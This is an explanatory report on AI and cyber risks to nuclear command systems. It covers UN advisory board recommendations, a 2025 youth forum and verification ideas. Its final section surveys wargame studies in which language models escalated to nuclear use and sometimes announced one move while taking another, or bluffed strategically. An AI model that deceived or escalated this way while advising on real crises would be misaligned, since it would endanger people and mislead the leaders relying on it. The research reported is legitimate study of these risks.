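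The Board called the combination of AI, ICT and nuclear weapons urgent but discussed its parts separately. It warned about AI in nuclear command systems and then about cyber activity against those systems, without explaining how one could make the other worse. Readers have to infer a mechanism, for example by connecting the data poisoning in paragraph 27 with the cyber activity in paragraph 38.

The findings still matter as expert opinion. The board's 2025 members included experts or former officials from the United States, Russia, China and India, and the report records no dissent. This suggests that people from rival nuclear powers share the concern, but it does not show how likely the feared events are.

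### Five pathways and 17 recommendations

The Board grouped its recommendations into five "pathways". Fourteen of the recommendations are for member states and three are for the Secretary-General.

| Pathway | Recommendations | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| International law | 1–5 | Obey existing law; review new weapons; consider new rules; act against malicious use |
| Opportunities and risks | 6–7 | Invest in technology for verification; agree on categories of risk |
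| Existing forums | 8–10 | Discuss military AI in the General Assembly; draft guiding principles; bring scientific advisers together |
| Preparedness | 11–13 | Exchange information; train officials; fund a UNIDIR database of good practices |
| Wider participation | 14–17 | Consider a summit before 2030; involve companies and the public; return to the subject later |

The word "nuclear" does not appear in any of the Board's recommendations. The Board called human control of nuclear decisions essential but did not recommend that nuclear-armed states commit to it. In 2024, Board members discussed a possible statement on emerging technologies by the five permanent members of the Security Council, but the final recommendations do not include one. A government could probably follow all 17 recommendations without changing its nuclear command system.

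Some of the recommendations could still be useful if states chose to apply them to NC3. The most promising is recommendation 7, on common categories of risk. In 2024 the Board discussed a matrix that would sort technologies by their technical characteristics, risk and governance, to help decide whether states should monitor, regulate or prohibit them. If states used such a matrix for nuclear command, they might prohibit AI that can order a launch, regulate AI that interprets warning data, and only monitor AI that schedules maintenance. They could then discuss each use separately instead of accepting or rejecting "AI in NC3" as a whole.

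In Recommendation 2, the Board asks states to review whether new weapons comply with international law and to share how they conduct these reviews. States may not review warning software this way because it is not obviously a weapon. In Recommendation 4, the Board suggests that states define technologies by their intended purpose when acting against malicious use. This approach would suit AI because the same image-recognition program can find crop disease or missile launchers, and a list of forbidden products would soon be out of date.

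Under recommendations 3 and 5, states would look for gaps in the law and fill them with good practices, norms or binding agreements. The Board mentioned a framework instrument as one option and cited the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as an example. That convention sets general rules and has separate protocols on particular weapons. A similar structure would let states agree on the easier subjects first, but a protocol on nuclear command would still need the consent of the nuclear-armed states it would restrict.

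In Recommendation 8, the Board refers the issue of military AI to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command later in 2025. In Recommendation 9, the Board asks the Disarmament Commission, a UN body open to all member states, to write principles that also cover combinations of new technologies. In Recommendation 16, it encourages technology companies to adopt codes on the military use of their products. A company could use such a code to refuse to supply AI models for nuclear launch decisions, though the Board did not give this example.

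The Board also considered a permanent UN body to monitor scientific and technological developments that affect peace and security, but decided that the idea needed more discussion. Such a body could have compared governments' public statements about AI in NC3 over time and alerted states to new risks, but it would have had little access to secret systems. The Board instead recommended regular meetings between the chairs of existing scientific advisory bodies. These would cost less, but nobody would be responsible for following this subject continuously. The Board also asked to return to military technology in a future programme, although the United Nations lists confidence-building measures as the Board's theme for 2026–2027.

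### How AI could help to verify disarmament

The Board also thought AI could make disarmament agreements easier to check. It suggested using AI to analyse satellite images of nuclear arsenals and expected that wider access to such images would let civil society groups do some of this work.

Under a hypothetical treaty limiting mobile missile launchers, each state would declare how many it had and where it kept them. Satellites would photograph the declared bases and other possible sites. A program trained on labelled images would search the photographs for launchers, new shelters and unusual vehicle tracks, and compare its results with the declarations. Analysts would check anything that did not match, seek confirmation from another source and ask the state for an explanation. If doubts remained and the treaty allowed it, inspectors could visit the site.

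Suppose satellites took 10,000 images a month, and ten of them showed an undeclared launcher. If the program recognised 90% of launchers and wrongly flagged 1% of the other images, it would produce

- 10 × 0.9 = 9 correct alerts, and
- 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones.

Only about 8% of the alerts would be correct, but analysts would examine just 109 images instead of 10,000, and they could spend days on each one. The same error rate would be far more dangerous in a missile warning centre, where officers have only minutes to decide whether an alert is real. This difference helps explain how the Board could welcome AI in verification but be alarmed by it in nuclear command.

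A state that wanted to cheat could hide launchers in tunnels, disguise them or try to corrupt the program's training data. In 2014 the Board said it was difficult to validate new kinds of data and meet standards of evidence. It also wanted international organisations to check information from states' own monitoring systems against other sources where possible. The same caution would apply to an AI alert, especially if it led one government to accuse another of breaking a treaty.

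Satellites cannot see warheads inside a building. The 2014 report noted that countries had previously verified the dismantling of warheads, and praised joint work by Norway and the United Kingdom, but concluded that fully verifying states' declarations was still difficult. Inspectors need proof that an object is a warhead, while its owner has to keep the design secret. One solution is an instrument that measures radiation from a closed container and shows only whether the object inside passes the test. If that instrument used AI, both sides would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the software.

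The 2025 report also suggests using blockchain to track stockpiles. A blockchain is a shared record in which each new entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one. If someone changed the entry for a weapon's transfer, its fingerprint would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. The mismatch would reveal the change, but it would not reveal an entry that was false from the start, so inspectors would still have to compare the records with the actual weapons.

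Satellite monitoring can also threaten stability. A program that counts mobile launchers once a month helps verify a treaty, but one that follows them in real time could help an attacker destroy them. Treaty partners could reduce this risk by sharing only delayed images, but they could not stop a rival from using its own satellites.

None of these methods could verify a promise to keep AI out of launch decisions. Such a promise would be as hard to check as a pledge not to carry out cyber intrusions. Verification could help most with limits on weapons, but the nuclear risks that alarmed the Board come largely from software.

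### Whether dialogue on these combinations lags behind

The Board described discussions of how new technologies combine with existing weapons as fragmented and insufficient. Its own list of UN forums partly supports this. The working group on ICT security dealt with cyber operations but hardly discussed nuclear command. The expert group on lethal autonomous weapons had a narrower subject. According to UNODA, the Disarmament Commission began considering the broader subject of emerging technologies in 2024, as part of a new three-year cycle. Any of these forums could have touched on the combination, but none had it as its main task.

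The UN made some progress on military AI during the foresight exercise. In the 2024 report, members noted that the UN had no dedicated discussions on the subject. A year later, they welcomed a General Assembly resolution asking the Secretary-General for a report on it.

The complaint also applies to some kinds of dialogue more than others. NTI's American and Russian experts and the participants in UNIDIR's workshop had already discussed cyber threats to nuclear weapons. But in July 2025, governments had no regular forum for dealing with AI, cyber operations and nuclear command together. The General Assembly's later resolution reduced this gap, but governments cannot use a yearly resolution to discuss an intrusion or compare safeguards. In July 2026, delegates to the new Global Mechanism on ICT security still treated AI mainly as a tool for cyberattacks.

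### The two UN scientific panels

The UN has two scientific panels on related subjects. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who are meant to assess AI's effects independently of governments, companies and the UN itself. Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks* reports that Guterres told its first meeting that AI would shape peace and security for decades. But the General Assembly limited the panel's mandate to AI outside the military domain, which excludes nuclear command.

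The General Assembly created the 21-member Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War in December 2024. Its members are studying the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades later, and are due to report in 2027. Their mandate covers what would happen after nuclear weapons were used, so it does not include how AI or a cyber operation might lead to their use.

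Both panels could still contribute indirectly. Research on automation bias or data poisoning in civilian systems may also apply to warning centres, although officers there work under much greater time pressure. Better estimates of the damage from a nuclear war would clarify how much harm a mistaken launch could do, but not how likely such a launch is.

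## The October 2025 UN youth forum panel on AI, cyber and nuclear stability

On 16 October 2025, three months after the Advisory Board published its final report, UNODA convened a panel in New York on the "destabilizing effects" of AI and ICT on nuclear stability. The panel took place during the first UN Youth4Disarmament Forum, which South Korea funded. According to the United Nations, the forum's participants were between 18 and 29 years old, came from 24 countries and had spent five months attending webinars with experts. UNODA wanted the panel to help them improve the recommendations they were drafting for governments. The speakers gave their own views and issued no joint findings.

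Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's security and technology programme, thought people had generally underestimated progress in AI. His main point, as reported in UNODA's *United Nations Youth4Disarmament Forum hosts Expert Panel* (2025), was that states could easily avoid integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but that AI in nuclear decision-making could be a vulnerability. Beyza Ünal of UNODA described outdated technology and fragile supply chains in nuclear systems. Patricia Jaworek of the Nuclear Threat Initiative explained how AI had entered debates on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example through the Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament* (2025), a working paper by 14 states without nuclear weapons. She considered the problem political and institutional as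 well as technical.

Erika Campos, a Brazilian diplomat, pointed to two resolutions on AI and emerging technologies then before the General Assembly's First Committee. She also suggested working through nuclear-weapon-free zones and the UN's expert group on verifying disarmament. Countries in these zones have no nuclear command systems of their own, so they could help mainly by applying political pressure.

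Dina Tawfik, a forum participant from the Center for Energy and Security Studies, mentioned studies in which AI tended to choose more escalatory options, and warned about opaque algorithms and automation bias. Leonard Günzel, another participant, said that engineers receive too little education in responsible engineering. This matters for nuclear risk because someone who builds a tool for summarising intelligence reports may not know that its output could reach a president during a nuclear crisis.

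### Quantum computing and encryption

According to Youth4Disarmament, Ünal had also warned at the forum's July 2025 webinar that quantum computers could break the encryption that protects launch protocols and early-warning data.

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems, such as finding the factors of a very large number, that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time but a large enough quantum computer could. An intruder could record encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists. Old launch orders would have little value by then, but the recordings might reveal procedures. Forgery would be more dangerous, because many systems use the same mathematics for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. An intruder who could forge a satellite's signature could send false data to a warning centre. If AI software there turned the data into a clear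 report of an attack, neither the software nor the officers would have an obvious sign that it was false.

Systems whose users share a secret key in advance are much less exposed to quantum attack. The best general quantum attack known needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to break a 256-bit key, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion steps per second. Governments rarely say which method protects which part of NC3, so outsiders cannot tell how much of NC3 Ünal's warning applies to.

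### Why AI in the wider decision process is harder to exclude

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, had drawn a distinction similar to Persi Paoli's a month before the panel. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he argued that the gravest risks, such as automated launch authority, are well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe". A launch system has a known owner and strict rules, and leaders have little reason to give up the decision to launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that governments are unlikely ever to delegate a launch to machines.

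However, NC3 includes far more than the launch decision, and "easily" is too strong for the rest. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. Governments also define the term differently. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that in China it mainly means the software used for command and control, while the American definition covers much more infrastructure. Two governments could therefore both promise to keep AI out of NC3 and mean different things.

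Some uses of AI inside NC3 are also attractive. The European Leadership Network (2025) judged that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT were probably considering several. According to War on the Rocks, work on AI for the cyber security of American NC3 has continued. A government that kept AI out of NC3 altogether would have to defend its command networks without it, even against attackers who used it.

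Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. But in the same article, he quoted the head of US Strategic Command as saying that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". The two statements are compatible only if much of that use falls outside the formal procedures, where Persi Paoli thought the problem was harder.

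Intelligence analysis is the clearest example. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon uses AI mainly for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it used AI to support operations in Iran. Governments could not easily keep such work separate from nuclear decisions, because the same satellites, analysts and databases serve both. An AI system might identify vehicles in a photograph, and an analyst might use the result in a report on troop movements. That report might then support an assessment that a rival was preparing for nuclear war, and by then nobody may remember that the first step was automated.

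Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI, including language models, has contributed to an assessment behind nuclear options. He also wants studies of how errors could spread from conventional systems.

Labelling advice as AI-generated might prevent misplaced trust, but it might also lead officers to dismiss a correct warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), which drew on interviews, panel discussions and a tabletop exercise, found that participants strongly discounted information from AI decision-support tools. This is evidence against automation bias, at least when people know that the advice comes from AI and have time to think about it. The finding does not apply when they don't know the source.

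A simple "AI or no AI" rule would also treat very different uses alike. At a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025), one presenter rated logistics and predicting equipment repairs as low-risk. Presenters also worried less about output that people could check without time pressure. Some attendees had concerns about every role connected to nuclear decisions, including analysis and decision support, and knew of no process for assessing proposals to expand the use of AI. Whether people have the time and ability to check a system's output is a better guide to risk than whether the system officially belongs to NC3.

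### From a radar to a leader's decision

In their SIPRI study of AI in conventional forces, Chernavskikh and Palayer divide decision-support systems by function. Descriptive systems organise data into a picture of the situation, predictive systems estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive systems recommend what to do.

In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, near Pakistani nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that the missiles used AI for guidance and target recognition. An adviser to the Pakistani prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan's government had an interest in emphasising the danger, and the conflict ended without nuclear use.

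In the following hypothetical version, the defending country uses AI for conventional air defence and intelligence but has none in its NC3.

| Step | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | A sensor detects a fast, low-flying missile | The radar cannot show which warhead it carries |
| Descriptive software | The system combines radar tracks and marks the likely target | The map shows a command centre, but a nearby air base is also within the margin of error |
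| Predictive software | The system estimates the attacker's aim and next move | It infers intentions from a few past conflicts |
| Prescriptive software | The system ranks an immediate strike on enemy launchers first | Officers cannot see why it prefers this option |
| Written briefing | A language model condenses the results into three sentences | The summary omits the uncertainty and the source of the estimates |
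| Leader | The leader reads that an attack on nuclear command has begun | There is no time to ask how anyone knows |

Suppose the descriptive software gives an 80% chance that the missile is heading for the command centre. If it is, the predictive software gives a 70% chance that the attacker wants to disable nuclear command. If that is the aim, it gives a 60% chance that more missiles will follow. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. But the briefing might simply say that the enemy has begun a campaign against nuclear command. The leader would then treat a one-in-three possibility as a fact, and might disperse nuclear weapons or prepare to use them. This could happen even if the state kept its promise that a human would make the decision.

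Chernavskikh and Palayer are most sceptical of the predictive step. They accept that software can answer physical questions well, such as where a missile will land, but doubt that it can infer intentions or resolve. More capable AI could improve estimates of both, but some uncertainty would remain because a rival government may not have decided what to do next.

The risk also varies by country. Russia and the United States keep some weapons ready to launch within minutes, so a mistaken briefing could have consequences sooner there than in a state that stores warheads away from their launchers. Some states also require a group of people to approve nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer think human authorisation at several points could reduce the danger, but it would add little protection if everyone relied on the same briefing. They also suggest training users to challenge AI recommendations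 and compare information from several sources. In the example, an officer could ask the radar crew for the original track, if there was time.

AI could also raise nuclear risk by making conventional weapons better at finding and destroying nuclear forces. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bomber bases and early-warning radars. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drone attacks among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer connect this with Russia's concern about such strikes.

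They expect the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to survive such threats in the near term, and consider smaller arsenals more vulnerable. But the mere expectation of such threats can affect military planning. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argued for mobile land-based missiles partly because AI and better sensors might expose submarines.

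The SIPRI study mainly argues for how these failures could happen. It describes itself as a first step and does not estimate how often any of them would occur. Automation bias and opaque software also predate modern AI, so the case that AI makes things worse depends on how widely armed forces use it and how much checking they give up for speed.

### Is old technology a weakness or a protection?

Ünal told the October panel that many NC3 and weapons production systems still rely on outdated technology. Even if the equipment works well, its manufacturers may have stopped fixing flaws or making spare parts, and buying replacements from unfamiliar suppliers gives someone a chance to tamper with them. Old computers may also keep few records of who has used them, which makes intruders harder to detect.

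She also said that cyber technology develops faster than states can integrate new technology into existing nuclear weapons. For example, a system designed in 2025, installed in 2035 and used for 30 years would have to withstand attackers in 2065. Engineers could update its software in the meantime, but each update would need testing and would give intruders another opportunity.

Knight-Boyle argues, by contrast, that old equipment in American NC3 can be safer because it is isolated. Its small, simple programs are also easier for engineers to check completely, and decades of use have revealed many of their faults. Unfamiliar equipment may slow attackers, but it may also slow defenders, because few people still know how to repair it.

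Much of this disagreement comes from confusing age with isolation. An isolated network can use modern equipment, and a modern network can include old computers. Isolation protects against remote attacks, but not against attacks through suppliers or by insiders. Age alone offers much weaker protection, especially now that AI can help attackers study unfamiliar software.

An old system connected to a new one is probably the most exposed. Its designers may have assumed that every incoming message came from a trusted source, but that assumption is unsafe once other networks can send it data. AI decision support makes such connections more likely because it needs data from many sensors. A one-way link could limit the damage by letting old warning equipment send data to the AI software while preventing an intruder in the software from sending anything back. The intruder could still alter what the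 software showed to officers, so the officers would also need a direct view of the original data.

Neither side has much public evidence about actual nuclear systems. GAO reviewed security tests that found serious flaws in American weapons under development. New equipment is therefore not necessarily secure, but GAO did not compare it with old, isolated systems.

### What the young participants proposed

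The participants presented a draft of their outcome document on 17 October and later revised it. Youth4Disarmament published the final version with a disclaimer that its views are those of the participants and do not necessarily reflect those of the UN, UNODA or member states. The document's eight recommendations are therefore not UN policy, even though UNODA organised the forum and the text is on a UN website.

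The participants want a working group on emerging technologies and nuclear risk that would develop common terms, classify risks and write templates for national reports. They named several settings where it could operate, including the First Committee, the NPT, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and meetings of the five permanent members of the Security Council. The choice would determine who took part, since the First Committee includes all UN members, but four nuclear-armed states are outside the NPT and none of the nine has joined the prohibition treaty. At the forum's opening, Germany's disarmament ambassador in Geneva suggested that summits on responsible military AI might suit such discussions better than the Conference on Disarmament, according to UNODA (2025).

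They also want nuclear-armed states to pledge not to use AI in launch authorisation and not to give nuclear delivery systems autonomy. Governments could accept the first part relatively easily, but the second would need a definition of autonomy, because a ballistic missile already guides itself after launch. A strict version of the pledge could rule out Russia's Poseidon underwater drone.

The participants propose isolating warning systems from launch systems to prevent a technical failure from causing a launch. As with Sethi's similar proposal, a leader could still order a launch in response to a false warning.

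National reporting comes closest to addressing Persi Paoli's harder problem. Nuclear-armed states would disclose where they use or explore AI in functions related to nuclear weapons, and explain how humans oversee it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also calls for independent audits. Governments could report on broad functions without naming equipment, for example by stating whether AI helps interpret warning data and whether officers can check its output against the original sensor readings. But a conventional intelligence tool might not count as related to nuclear weapons, so the reports could miss the route that SIPRI describes.

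The document also includes a pledge not to carry out cyber operations that disrupt NC3, along with proposals on space security, verification and youth participation.

### What governments have done with the proposals

Diplomats responded warmly when the draft was presented, but mostly in general terms. Speakers from Costa Rica and Canada stressed inclusion, and Thailand's representative discussed both the risks and the benefits of technology. Egypt's representative, Amr Essam, went furthest, praising the participants' work and reaffirming the importance of excluding AI from NC3, according to UNODA's *United Nations Youth4Disarmament Forum Hosts Side Event* (2025). Excluding AI from NC3 is broader than the participants' proposal on launch authorisation, and UNODA's use of the word "reaffirmed" suggests that Egypt already held this position.

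Youth4Disarmament reported that Finland's UN mission hosted the launch of the final document, but this does not mean Finland endorsed the recommendations. The UN planned to send the document to First Committee delegations and promote it at the two treaty review conferences in 2026. By then, the resolutions Campos had mentioned were already under discussion, so any overlap between them and the document is not evidence that governments followed the participants' advice.

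The NPT was a difficult place to start. In *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, Alvira (2025) found the treaty's discussions of AI vague and expected resistance to sensitive subjects such as nuclear command. She suggested starting with technical uses, such as helping inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Future-Proofing the NPT* (2026), a youth-led side event at the review conference on 30 April, covered nuclear weapons and emerging technologies. But the conference ended without consensus, as Flatoff, Liang and Clarke (2026) reported in *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*.

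The closest match so far came on 4 December 2026, when the parties to the prohibition treaty warned that AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems could increase nuclear risk. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The story mentions neither the youth document nor a working group, and there is no public sign that any government has formally proposed a working group like the one the participants described.

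## Experiments that put language models in charge of simulated nuclear crises

At the October 2025 youth forum, Dina Tawfik mentioned studies in which AI tended to choose more escalatory options. In such studies, researchers assign language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) the roles of national leaders or their advisers. Results range from nuclear use in almost every game to nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers, and much of the difference comes from the rules of each test.

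### The first experiments, in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models. In each simulation, copies of a single model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often suddenly. Some started arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most, GPT-4-Base, had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the behaviour they prefer.

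In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. The simulation had no nuclear options, so it does not show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

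### The King's College London tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a much more detailed nuclear simulation, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played every rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led invented states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Alpha had 1,944 warheads but only 16 army divisions, while Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

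In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Payne wrote in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that he wanted to learn why models made their choices as well as what they chose.

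The models chose from 30 actions. They read a description of each action but did not see the score the simulation gave it.

| Hidden value | Action | Use in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender | Never |
| 0 | Return all forces to their starting positions | 45 times |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration | This level or higher in all 21 games |
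| 450 | Hit a military target with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon | This level or higher in 20 games |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender | This level or higher in 16 games |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres | Three times, once on purpose |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but this figure probably needs a small correction. It seems to count every action scored at 450 or higher, and two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats. Payne also mentions three cases in which a state made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if those were three separate games in which no weapon was used later, 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, would still have included nuclear use. News reports could easily confuse the figure for tactical use with the one for signalling, because both sides also made nuclear threats or signals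 in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95% for signalling in its headline and 95% for tactical use in a quotation from Payne.

Threats rarely worked. Of 285 explicit conditional threats, only 27% led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn.

### Deception and deadlines

The models used their announcements strategically. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, which built trust. When the stakes were higher, it usually did more than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall, and it sometimes went beyond them even when the stakes were low. It described its reputation for unpredictability as an asset.

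GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it lost to every other model and reached the level of tactical nuclear use only 17% of the time. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, with victory for whoever held more territory, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. When it was behind on the last turn of one such game, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

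In another game, GPT-5.2 threatened a nuclear strike on turn 18 but took only conventional action. On turn 19 it announced several tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action. Gemini had learned to dismiss GPT-5.2's threats and predicted a conventional attack. A random accident in the simulation then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, but leaves open whether it did so intentionally. Because the last announcement was true, the game shows the danger of repeated bluffing at least as clearly as it shows deception.

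Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story that came with it. The games with deadlines also had the most alarming briefings, including ones about an imminent nuclear attack and the overthrow of the government. However, he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the imminent-attack story when no deadline was enforced, which supports his explanation.

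### Tests that found more restraint

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, asked eight models to advise real countries. Of their 151 scenarios, 76 were about escalation and offered five options, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

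Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision as advisers to a nuclear-armed state. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory. Five models launched in most runs under every condition. With English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, but it launched in 90% of runs when it would otherwise lose.

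GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments:

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Play a long game against another model or itself | Reached tactical-use level in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Win within 12 to 20 turns | Reached it in every game |
| Touchent, in English | Choose one move when a launch ensures victory | Launched in every run |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real country | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

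These percentages are not directly comparable, because a long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be about 47% (1 − 0.98³¹). Game length could therefore explain only part of the gap between 2% and 95%.

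Leo Keay used more concrete scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and ran them hundreds of times. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the London defence institute RUSI, he reports that nuclear use was usually limited and that stalemates, pauses and bargaining were the most common outcomes. A side tended to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose a conventional war. Keay found the same in exercises with people, but he had given the model lessons from wargames, so the two results are not fully independent. He gives no figures for how often either side used nuclear weapons.

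### How the design of a test can produce escalation

Wording can change a model's choice even when the strategic position stays the same. Touchent's prompt told models that their leaders expected them to win, and did not mention civilians. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with the prompt in English and in none with the prompt in Japanese. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may explain this, but could not check without access to the training data. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike instead of calling the exercise a game.

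Scoring can make restraint a losing strategy. In Payne's simulation, victory depended on territory, and the less escalatory side lost territory. Nuclear combat weakened both sides' forces, but the scoring deducted nothing for destroyed cities. Payne finds it striking that no model made a concession, and suggests that training may have made surrender hard to learn. A simpler explanation is that under the rules a concession gave ground to the opponent, and some briefings warned that backing down would lose the state its allies.

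Time limits remove the reason to wait. A side that is behind with ten turns left can still hope to recover without nuclear weapons, but on the last turn it has nothing to lose by using them if the rules ignore the destruction. Real leaders would have to live with the consequences after the deadline.

A fixed list of actions can leave out what a model would otherwise recommend. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all subjects, most of the 40 alternatives they proposed were close to a listed option, often with added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one had a nuclear element. The list therefore simplified the models' advice but probably did not hide a strong tendency to recommend using nuclear weapons.

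### How one new instruction brought nuclear weapons into a game

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had language models play two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. In the first version, the players set their own goals and made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

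A calculation shows how such an instruction could have this effect. Suppose Red values victory at 100, a compromise at 60 and a failed nuclear strike at 0, and a strike has a 30% chance of achieving victory.

- **Red sets its own goals:** a strike is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, and a compromise is worth 60, so Red compromises.
- **Red must resolve the dispute on its own terms:** a compromise now counts as failure and is worth 0, so Red strikes.
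- **The rules also deduct 50 for a failed strike:** a strike is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, so Red compromises again.

Red's chance of success is the same in every case. The instruction makes a strike attractive by removing the value of a compromise, and adding a penalty for failure reverses the decision. The numbers are invented, and a language model may not reason this way.

League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times. The game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves, and they say they do not know which difference mattered. They suggest, only as a hypothesis, that escalation comes from a game's objectives and not from the models' dispositions.

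The other experiments suggest that both matter. Payne's models behaved very differently under the same rules. In one scenario about a threatened alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats and finished in 16 turns. Touchent's models also made opposite choices when given the same prompt.

### Criticism of AI wargames

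In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that these games show how language models behave, not how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Researchers normally use wargames to study human judgement, including how players explain their choices afterwards. Panda and Reddie also expect models to escalate because published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing the threat.

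Payne accepts much of this. He describes his work as a study of "machine psychology" and says that models could help researchers explore human crises only after careful comparison with human reasoning. Despite the criticism, the results are still relevant to AI advisers, because if a military adopts a model that learned mainly from texts about coercion, the model's advice may reflect those texts.

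Matlin (2026) notes in *Position* that some wargames also use a language model as the referee, so the same kind of program proposes actions and decides their results. The referee might treat a vague military move as a major attack, and the players would then respond to an escalation that it had created. In the 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, a model summarised the results of each day for the players. Payne's game avoided this particular problem by calculating territory and losses with fixed rules.

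Matlin argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy without a safety case, a documented argument that others can check. But Matlin supports using open-ended games as stress tests to find failures in AI systems that might influence decisions. Such tests are useful even if the scenarios are artificial, provided nobody treats the failure rate as a forecast.

### What the results mean for decision support

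There is no public evidence that any state lets a language model decide on nuclear use, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) opposes letting AI make such decisions. The experiments are more relevant to decision-support systems.

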